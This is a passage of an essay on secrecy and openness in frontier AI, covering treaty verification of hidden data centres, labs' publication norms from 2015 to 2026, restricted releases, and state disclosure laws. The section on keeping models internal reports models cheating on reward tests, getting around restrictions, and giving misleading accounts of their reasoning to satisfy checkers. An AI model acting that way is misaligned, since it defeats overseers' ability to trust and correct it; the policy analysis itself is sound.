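If governments agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre must be for inspectors to be likely to miss it. The best physical sign is the cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s gives off about as much heat as a much larger office block, so it needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A smaller data centre can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

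The last column of this table, calculated separately, shows how long 10^26 operations would take. This assumes that each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed and that training uses 40 per cent of this.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 10 months |
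| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 8 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 80 years |

Satellites can therefore probably find a data centre that is just big enough to train, within a year, a model like most of the 2026 Claude models. But if better methods cut the necessary computing power to a tenth, a site with 1,000 chips could train such a model in ten months, and it would look like thousands of other buildings.

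The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is also thin. It comes from one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample. They think nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their rough upper limit is about a million chips, the number they expect would remain unaccounted for after a determined effort to trace owners.

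A state might hide its data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically possible. The main obstacle is maintenance, because chips fail often during a large training run and somebody has to replace them. Power would be less of a problem. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much electricity as 100,000 H100s need. Such a site would make sense only for a state that cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed. Inspectors would struggle to find it by its heat, except in shallow or calm water, but underwater microphones might pick it up.

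Inspectors could use other evidence besides images. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors collect records from suppliers of specialised data-centre parts and check building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart add spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, which governments could start using in less than a year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods, including a group aimed at covert projects. A cheating state would have to defeat several of these methods at once, and a single unhappy engineer could expose a project it had spent years building in secret.

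The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* imagines that the United States and China agree to put all their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. They would find existing chips by looking for the biggest sites and following sales records for the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the forecasters expect this to locate 98.5 per cent of chips. They calculate that a country secretly using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to develop an AI that could give it a decisive advantage.

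Plan A would make improvements in training methods public, on the theory that nobody could exploit them without a large, visible data centre. The LessWrong user backslashN thought Kaplan's figures were very bad news for this plan. If frontier models need less computing power than the forecasters assumed, a hidden project could make better use of the published methods. Another commenter concluded that the agreement could not safely last as long. Openness about methods therefore makes a secret project easier, even when the openness is meant to keep an agreement fair.

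Simple arithmetic supports the worry. If 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips went missing, that would be about 300,000. If each were as fast as an H100, they could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days. The ten-year estimate must therefore rest on the other work a project has to do, including experiments, and on how far a dangerous AI would exceed today's models. Nesov similarly replied to backslashN that the capabilities that matter most may need several times more computing power than the models Kaplan described. Ten years now looks optimistic, but a cheating state would still have to do the research with a small fraction of the chips available to everyone else.

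### The lone inventor and the guarded company

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the dangers of AI, has considered secrecy from the point of view of somebody who builds an AGI alone. If the inventor announces it, criminals, companies and governments may all try to steal it. They may also lock him up, to stop him from telling anybody else or to make him explain how it works. Keeping quiet protects him, but then he can't sell the invention, get credit for it or ask for help making it safe.

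Yampolskiy proposed a partial solution based on *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic technique that lets a person prove he knows something without revealing it. The inventor could have his AI solve problems that nobody else could, then publish only the answers, which would prove his claim while keeping his method secret. But a convincing proof would make him a target for kidnapping. It would also help rivals by showing that AGI was possible, as o1 helped DeepSeek.

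Nobody could train a frontier model alone today, so the dilemma of Yampolskiy's lone inventor is now mostly a problem for companies. A company with a secret AGI might fear that its government would take control of the project and that foreign states would try to steal it. Unlike the inventor, it can afford guards and lawyers, but any of its employees could face the same threats and offers that he would.

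Most people in the debate want developers to protect their weights better. One objection is that good security makes racing more attractive, because the first developer to build AGI could keep all the benefits if nobody could steal it. Few companies would pay to train a model that anybody could steal as soon as it was finished.

This is plausible, but investors have paid for models that a capable state could probably steal. In 2025 they put $40 billion into OpenAI. One reason may be that a model can be profitable even if it is likely to be stolen. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and earns $50 billion if nobody steals it, or $15 billion if somebody does. With a 90 per cent chance of theft, it earns $18.5 billion on average, so it is still worth training. Cutting the chance of theft to 10 per cent raises the average to $46.5 billion. Better security therefore makes the race more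 profitable, but weak security doesn't prevent it.

Security also takes time. Anthropic postponed its next training run partly to protect its weights better, according to Tech Trenches. And a leader that knows rivals can't steal its work is freer to spend its lead on testing. The objection is weaker still for anyone who mainly fears misuse, since a stolen model could reach terrorists and criminals who would never have been able to train one.

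## How publication norms changed from 2015 to 2026

In 2015 the large AI companies published much of their research, and OpenAI's founders promised to share even more. By the end of 2026 OpenAI and its main rivals no longer published how they built their best models, and their staff were using some models that nobody outside the companies could buy.

Developers who withhold their work usually cite safety or competition, and in 2026 governments also began to intervene. Most developers probably had several motives at once, but the evidence sometimes shows which mattered most. A developer who fears misuse can be expected to withhold whatever a criminal could use, and can release it if the danger turns out to be small. If the main concern is competition, the developer can be expected to withhold whatever would help its competitors, for as long as it would help them. When a government is behind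 the decision, it has usually issued an order or made a request.

### Why companies published at all

A company that publishes its research gives it to its competitors, so it needs a reason to publish. Bostrom discussed two in his 2017 paper on openness. Researchers who come from universities want a reputation in their field, and many will avoid an employer that won't let them publish. A company also has to keep up with discoveries made elsewhere, which is easier if its own scientists take part in the field, hear about new work early and understand it well enough to use it.

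Emails released through a lawsuit show how much recruitment mattered to OpenAI. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Elon Musk tells Sam Altman three days before the public launch that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay, so the chance to work in the open for a nonprofit had to make up some of the difference. Early in 2016 it was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Facebook was paying one of the people OpenAI wanted $800,000 a year, and Google was paying another $765,000, mostly in shares.

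But researchers at Google and Facebook could publish too, so OpenAI was offering them more of a freedom they already had. If only one company had stopped publishing, it would have lost researchers to the others. If all the leading companies stopped at about the same time, researchers who wanted to work on the best models would have nowhere more open to go. This may be why the norm of publishing lasted for years and then weakened quickly.

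### OpenAI's founding promise

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and would share any patents with the world. As a nonprofit, it would try to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders".

The founders had already discussed exceptions. In June 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they keep talking about which work to open-source and which to withhold. In November he said the bylaws would require the board's consent before anybody released technology that might endanger humanity. The announcement did not mention this rule. The following March, a fact checker from *Wired* asked Greg Brockman, another founder, whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He drafted an answer saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better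 not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had explained why in January 2016. Musk had forwarded his colleagues Scott Alexander's essay about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, which someone had sent him with a request for counterarguments. Sutskever mostly accepted its argument about hard takeoffs. He wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

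TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concludes from this email that the company's openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That seems right about sharing the science, but the founders probably did want to spread the technology widely. In June 2015, Altman privately told Musk that a "distributed version of the future" seemed safest, and he wasn't trying to recruit anyone with that message. A company can spread the use of AI by selling or giving away access, so Sutskever could give up publication and still pursue this aim.

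The email is also good evidence that safety was a real motive, because when Sutskever wrote it, OpenAI was a three-week-old nonprofit with no product to protect. But he did not say how close to AGI OpenAI should get before becoming less open, or who would decide, so his colleagues could later use the same principle to justify secrecy that mainly helped the business.

### The staged release of GPT-2

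OpenAI first withheld a major model for safety reasons in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced the model, GPT-2, a text generator trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for running it. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam.

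OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision. Its researchers knew that others could build a similar model, but they thought few would do so at first, which would give everyone time to discuss the consequences.

In May 2019 OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 in stages, putting out each larger version only after seeing how people used the smaller ones. The first version had 124 million parameters, and OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile it gave four research institutions access to the larger models. One of them, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, looked at how extremists might use GPT-2, and researchers at Cornell University studied how easily its text could fool people.

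OpenAI also monitored websites and forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but that OpenAI found no direct misuse. Those people showed little technical skill, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have given some of the people involved the idea. The monitoring covered only public forums and could not rule out misuse by governments or skilled criminals.

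Others soon built their own versions of GPT-2 despite OpenAI's delay in releasing it. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated the model and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. The Decoder quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought at the time that a staged release was not very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without providing evidence.

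Safety concerns explain this episode better than commercial motives do. OpenAI withheld the weights, which a spammer would need, and published the model's size and general design, which would help a competitor more. Nine months after the announcement, having found little misuse, it released the weights, although it could have kept them to sell. The announcement brought OpenAI a lot of attention, but it could have had that without releasing the weights. Other developers briefly copied the approach. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their GROVER model in steps, and the start-up Hugging Face withheld some of its internal models.

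OpenAI gave customers access to GPT-3 over the internet instead of letting them download it. This let the company watch for misuse and cut off those responsible, which would have been impossible once people had downloaded the model. The company could also charge for every use. From then on, the safest way to release a model was usually also the most profitable, which makes it much harder to tell whether a company restricted access for safety or for profit.

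### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, according to the company's reply to Musk (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, so the founders decided to create a for-profit company that could attract investors.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's capabilities and limitations but gives almost no information about how OpenAI built it. It omits the model's size and architecture, and the hardware, computing power, data and method used to train it. OpenAI had published some of this information even for GPT-2. It gave two reasons for withholding it, "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models, and said it would share further details with outsiders who could advise on how to weigh these concerns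 against the scientific value of openness.

If OpenAI's safety concern was misuse, commercial interest explains the details it withheld about GPT-4 much better than safety does. A criminal has no use for the number of parameters, but a competitor can use it, along with the training method and the amount of data, to decide what to build and how much to spend.

Safety can still explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design if the company feared a race and wanted to keep its lead, which Bostrom argued gives a developer time to be careful. A company protecting its profits would withhold the same details, but a cautious one might release them once they no longer helped rivals. By December 2024, anyone could download a Chinese model about as good as GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, so knowing GPT-4's size could no longer have helped a rival much. Yet outsiders still had to rely on leaked figures about GPT-4's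 training. OpenAI had published GPT-2 when its reason for caution weakened, but it seems to have kept GPT-4's design private out of habit or commercial interest.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, complaining that the nonprofit had become "a closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, its largest backer, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI answered by publishing Sutskever's email and Musk's reply, and argued that Musk had always understood that the mission did not require OpenAI to open-source AGI. In the main text of its answer, OpenAI quoted the email but stopped just before Sutskever's remark about recruitment.

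The emails greatly weaken the claim that OpenAI deceived Musk about openness. Musk agreed in writing, three weeks after the launch, that the company could stop sharing its science. He also took part in talks about a for-profit company, and by OpenAI's account he wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. But people who joined OpenAI or gave it money because of the founding announcement had not seen these emails, and Musk's private agreement doesn't show what they had a right to expect.

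The court dismissed Musk's claims against OpenAI because he filed them too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken its promises. A jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony in spring 2026 and took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year filing deadline, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict on 18 May and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Under the verdict form, jurors who found that Musk was too late were to skip the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

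Musk said he would appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary from around October 2026, he had asked the judge for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately, but she had not yet granted one. His remaining claims against OpenAI and Microsoft concern competition and false advertising. OpenAI has also brought claims, and a court-appointed mediator is trying to settle the whole dispute. Musk's companies have a separate case about how OpenAI and Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Apple has settled and that the trial against OpenAI will begin in Texas on 15 March 2027. These cases are unlikely to settle whether a laboratory that promises openness has to keep its promise.

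### Google DeepMind's limits on publication

Google researchers introduced the transformer in a public paper in 2017. OpenAI, which later overtook Google in chatbots, used the architecture for GPT-2 and GPT-4. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had become much more reluctant to publish.

The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to parts of the report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer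 papers for general use now."

The six-month delay seems designed to protect a commercial lead, since it gives Google time to use an idea in a product before competitors can copy it. A laboratory would have no reason to expect an idea it thought dangerous to become harmless in six months, although it might want the time to prepare defences. Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed its own models in a poor light and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. It is hard to think of a safety reason for withholding the first kind, but there could be one for the second, because a published flaw is easier to exploit. All this depends on anonymous sources, some of whom had left the company.

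Companies' poor record of publishing safety work in 2025 suggests that safety was not the main reason for their secrecy. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had said it expected sharing such work to become more important. But Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research, a research tool, weeks after releasing the tool, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. The companies had promised governments that they would publish these reports. Some later did much better, as Anthropic did with its long report on Claude Fable 5 in 2026, so haste may partly explain the failures of 2025.

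### Surveys of AGI projects and the transparency index

These cases involve a few famous companies, which may not be typical. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) was the first systematic attempt to count AGI projects. It used public information to identify 45 projects in 30 countries and recorded whether each had published source code. Most had, but only about half of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum had done so.

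Some of the fall from "most" to "about half" may reflect a wider search rather than a move towards secrecy, because the two surveys did not cover the same projects. Both also count a two-person project the same as one with thousands of employees, and a company could publish some of its code while keeping the important part private. The surveys are more useful as evidence about governments. Few of the projects had any military connection in either year, so state security probably had little to do with most developers' decisions about openness before 2020.

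Researchers at Stanford and other universities have since measured in more detail how much the biggest developers disclose. Each edition of their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 facts it discloses about its main model, such as where the data came from, how much computing power the company used and how it monitors users. The latest edition came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies.

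*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives averages of 41 for 2025 and 37 for 2023.

The fall in the average score exaggerates the change. The researchers added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would have been about 49, so these companies account for roughly half of the fall. The researchers also made several questions harder, so a company that disclosed the same things as before could have lost points.

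Other results from the index depend less on how it was scored. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own disclosures fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 and fifth and sixth in 2025. Anthropic rose from fifth to second, although it did not write its own report in 2025. All six faced the same questions in each edition, so Meta and OpenAI became less transparent relative to their competitors. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it.

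The companies also scored badly on disclosure about copyright, licences and personal information in their training data. Revealing whether a company had licences for its data could help someone sue it, but would not help a terrorist. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size. Companies that sell only to other businesses disclosed more about how they made their models, scoring on average about five times as many points on this as companies with consumer products. This is most likely because business customers ask for such information before they buy.

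Musk's xAI tied for the lowest score, 14. People who run leading AI companies seem to find similar reasons for secrecy whatever they have said about openness, though xAI's score doesn't refute Musk's complaint about OpenAI.

### Meta and the Chinese developers

For years Meta was the most prominent American company to give away its model weights, through its Llama series. But weights don't reveal how a company made a model, and Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in 2025. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. By November 2026 Meta was selling a model called Muse Ember, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports.

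Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason for caution, which was reasonable because Meta could never take back weights it had released. But Meta was also spending enormous sums on AI by then, which gave it a good reason to want paying customers. A company worried mainly about safety could have withheld the weights and still published more about how it trained and tested its models. Meta's low score in December 2025 suggests that it was not publishing much about either.

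Chinese companies have taken Meta's former position. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found in September that the strongest open-weight models were overwhelmingly Chinese. They included Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Baidu published the weights of another model in November. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many models, the Chinese open models' share of traffic rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to more than 45 per cent in April 2026, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026).

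These companies have a good commercial reason to publish weights. At least eight jurisdictions have restricted AI services hosted by the developers, but a foreign company that won't or can't send its data to China can still download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. The Chinese government also wants companies to publish weights, and promoted open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 and its five-year plan of March 2026. The commercial and political motives are hard to separate while both favor publishing. They would conflict if a Chinese company built the best model in the world and could make more money by keeping it private.

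Neither motive requires a company to explain how it made its model. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights, but they scored 32 and 26 on the transparency index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 important open releases came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium, which had no product to sell, released the weights, data and training code of its national model.

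Mozilla also found that one major American laboratory, unnamed in its summary, had returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. A company can therefore return to openness when it suits its interests, at least for models that are not its best.

### Governments and restricted releases in 2026

The American government had little direct influence on what companies released until 2026. On 12 June, an export order required Anthropic to stop providing Claude Fable 5 to foreign citizens. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Less than two weeks later, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman agreed but told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

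State security explains these two decisions, because the government ordered one and requested the other. It does not explain why companies had already kept their training methods secret for years. The government also did not oppose openness in general. According to Mozilla, officials debated banning open weights that summer and decided against it.

The companies had already begun to limit some releases themselves. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release Mythos Preview to the public until the company had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. Mythos could find tens of thousands of software flaws and write programs to exploit them. In September, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*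 (2026). In November, OpenAI offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to vetted users.

These restrictions resemble the one on GPT-2, but the companies had better evidence of danger. OpenAI had guessed in 2019 that people might use a text generator for propaganda, whereas Anthropic had watched Mythos break into software. The restrictions were also narrow. OpenAI sold Astra widely and limited only the abilities that would help an attacker most, as a company worried about misuse would. Both companies also had a reason to want the publicity that comes from having a model too powerful to release, because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. But if they had wanted only publicity, they could have got it from the test results and sold the models without restrictions.

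Companies sometimes keep models internal for reasons other than safety. In August Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for programming and producing data, and found it noticeably better than earlier models at many tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but did not say it was too dangerous. The company said it routinely trains experimental versions that it never intends to sell.

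### The debate about keeping models internal

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether anyone could safely release their companies' strongest models. It spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal discussions. Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, says employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

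They had two main technical worries. The first was that reinforcement learning can teach a clever model to cheat on the tests that determine its rewards, or to get around its restrictions. The second was that models were increasingly hiding their reasoning. Researchers often read a model's account of its thinking to see whether it is planning something harmful, but some of the most advanced systems had given misleading accounts that seemed meant to satisfy the people checking them.

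Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently shown how far their internal models were ahead of their public ones. A mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that one option under discussion was to offer such models only through products for businesses, scientists and mathematicians.

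Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company denied in its reply that its internal models were much stronger than its public ones.

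The employees' fears are evidence that safety is a real motive for withholding models, since withholding them loses the companies sales. Some of these employees also feared that executives would put profits first. But profit could also lead a company to keep its best model to itself. If a model can do much of the company's research, the company may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling it to customers, some of whom are competitors.

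How a company treats such a model internally could show which motive is stronger. If it worries only about customers misusing the model, it can reasonably let its own staff use it freely. If it worries that the model deceives the people supervising it, it should restrict staff use too, because the staff could also be deceived. OpenAI's decision to pause training in September fits the second worry. Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2 in August does not, though Model 2 may have been less troublesome than the systems that alarmed employees in November.

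The public can see very little of this. After the report appeared, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees who were raising the alarm.

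## Disclosure that stops short of releasing the system

A company could grant Casar's request without publishing any code. Its employees could tell the public what its internal models can do, what has gone wrong with them and why managers think they are safe, while the company kept the weights and training methods secret. Many people who reject both full openness and secrecy favour this kind of disclosure. They want outsiders to know enough to object, prepare or find mistakes, but not enough to build or run the system.

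The details depend on who receives each kind of information. The table shows one reasonable version.

| What the developer discloses | Public | Vetted researchers | Government | Rivals | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People can object before it is too late | Other states may start projects or sabotage this one |
| Capabilities | Test scores | Monitored use of the model | Full test results | Test scores | Society can prepare | Rivals learn what is possible |
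| Safety case | Redacted version | Fuller version, and experiments to check it | Full version | Redacted version | Outsiders can find mistakes | Details may reveal methods or weak points |
| Methods | No | Only what a safety check needs | In confidence, if at all | No | Experts can spot dangerous training practices | Rivals catch up, so the leader has less time |
| Weights | No | Experiments on the developer's own computers | The same | No | Researchers can study the model in depth | Anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards |

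The columns for the public and for rivals are identical because rivals can read anything the public can. A company can tell officials or researchers more, but only if it trusts them to keep the information confidential.

### Safety techniques and goals

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. He thought outsiders might help more with safety than with capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about what it can do. If a model can't write working code, its programs fail, but a model with dangerous goals may behave well for a long time. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's optimism. They also benefit from safety whoever does the work, so they have more reason to contribute to it than to improve somebody else's product. Bostrom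 noted that this last argument reverses for an unusually altruistic project, because openness might let in people less conscientious than its own staff.

He also generally welcomed openness about a project's values, plans and governance, which should help projects whose goals appeal to many people. Rivals who expect to gain from another project's success also have less reason to cut safety to beat it. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, such openness lowers enmity without changing the lead. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.5. But this works only if rivals believe the published goals, and any project can publish attractive goals it doesn't hold.

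Bostrom was less sure about disclosing capabilities. A government that can see how far a project has got knows when to take it over. Whether that is good depends on who would otherwise control the AI. He also mentioned sharing information only with selected audiences. Technocrats might prefer this because they fear a public row like the one over genetically modified crops in Europe, while believers in direct democracy would say that the decision is too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

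### What Kokotajlo and Ball proposed

In October 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball published a proposal in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They disagreed about the bill, but both thought the public could not sensibly debate AI policy without knowing what the companies were building.

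Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, without explaining how they had achieved it. A developer could do this through a government institute that kept the developer's name secret. Developers would also publish the goals and principles they trained their models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from a fault. They would publish their safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with redactions where necessary. Regulators would not have to approve the safety cases, because the purpose of publishing them was to let outsiders criticise them. Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, based on the last version of SB 1047.

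Companies could accept most of this without losing trade secrets. But a developer's own safety plan would define what counts as a major capability, so a company with a vague plan would have little to announce. Anonymity would also make it hard to hold anybody responsible.

Kokotajlo asked for much more in his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project. He wanted chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, and to say that doing so would be unsafe and unethical. Once a company's models reached certain scores on agreed tests, it would have to keep a public list of its internal models' best results on every important measure of capability. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would keep its safety case up to date and invite public comment. Employees could post their views of the safety case online,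 including criticism, without asking the company first.

The last proposal would take little effort and would be useful, since employees are most likely to know what a safety case leaves out. Kokotajlo accepted that the whole package would let some bad actors find things out sooner, but he thought company leaders and officials would exaggerate this drawback. The arguments in a safety case, for instance, would do little to help China in a race to build AGI. He was less confident about these policies than about the case against secrecy.

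Companies have supported a narrower form of disclosure. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* asks for public safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on particular models. These documents describe a company's precautions and its released products, but Kokotajlo was mainly worried about unreleased models.

### What the law requires

The state laws that followed are closer to Anthropic's version than to Kokotajlo's, although they do cover internal models to some extent.

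| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach models used only internally? | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Yes, mostly through confidential reports to the state | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes, in the same way | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes, and auditors check compliance | 72 hours |
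| European Union, AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in force | Mostly no | "Without undue delay" |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each developer must follow its own framework, but an analysis by the California State Assembly points out that the bill sets no particular standard for what the framework should contain.

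A developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys. The law defines deploying as making a model available to somebody else, so a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't have to publish a report on it. Its framework does have to cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so a few officials may learn about a dangerous internal model that the public probably won't hear about.

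New York's law is very similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the governor has signed the final version. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), forbids large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns the company and whom to contact. The statement doesn't have to describe the models. But a new state office can require companies to report or publish more, so New York could later demand information about internal models without passing another law.

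The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may make the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but does not have to decide whether its models are safe.

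Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's AI Act, which requires disclosure directly to regulators. The European duties apply to companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model which writes much of a product's code is essential to it, but a model used only for research would probably be exempt.

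All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations to train. If he and the laws count operations in the same way, a company could release some of the world's best models without having to publish the reports that the laws require for frontier models. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027.

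A government project might also be exempt from SB 53. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved in a secret AGI project, so these exceptions could matter in the case that worries him most.

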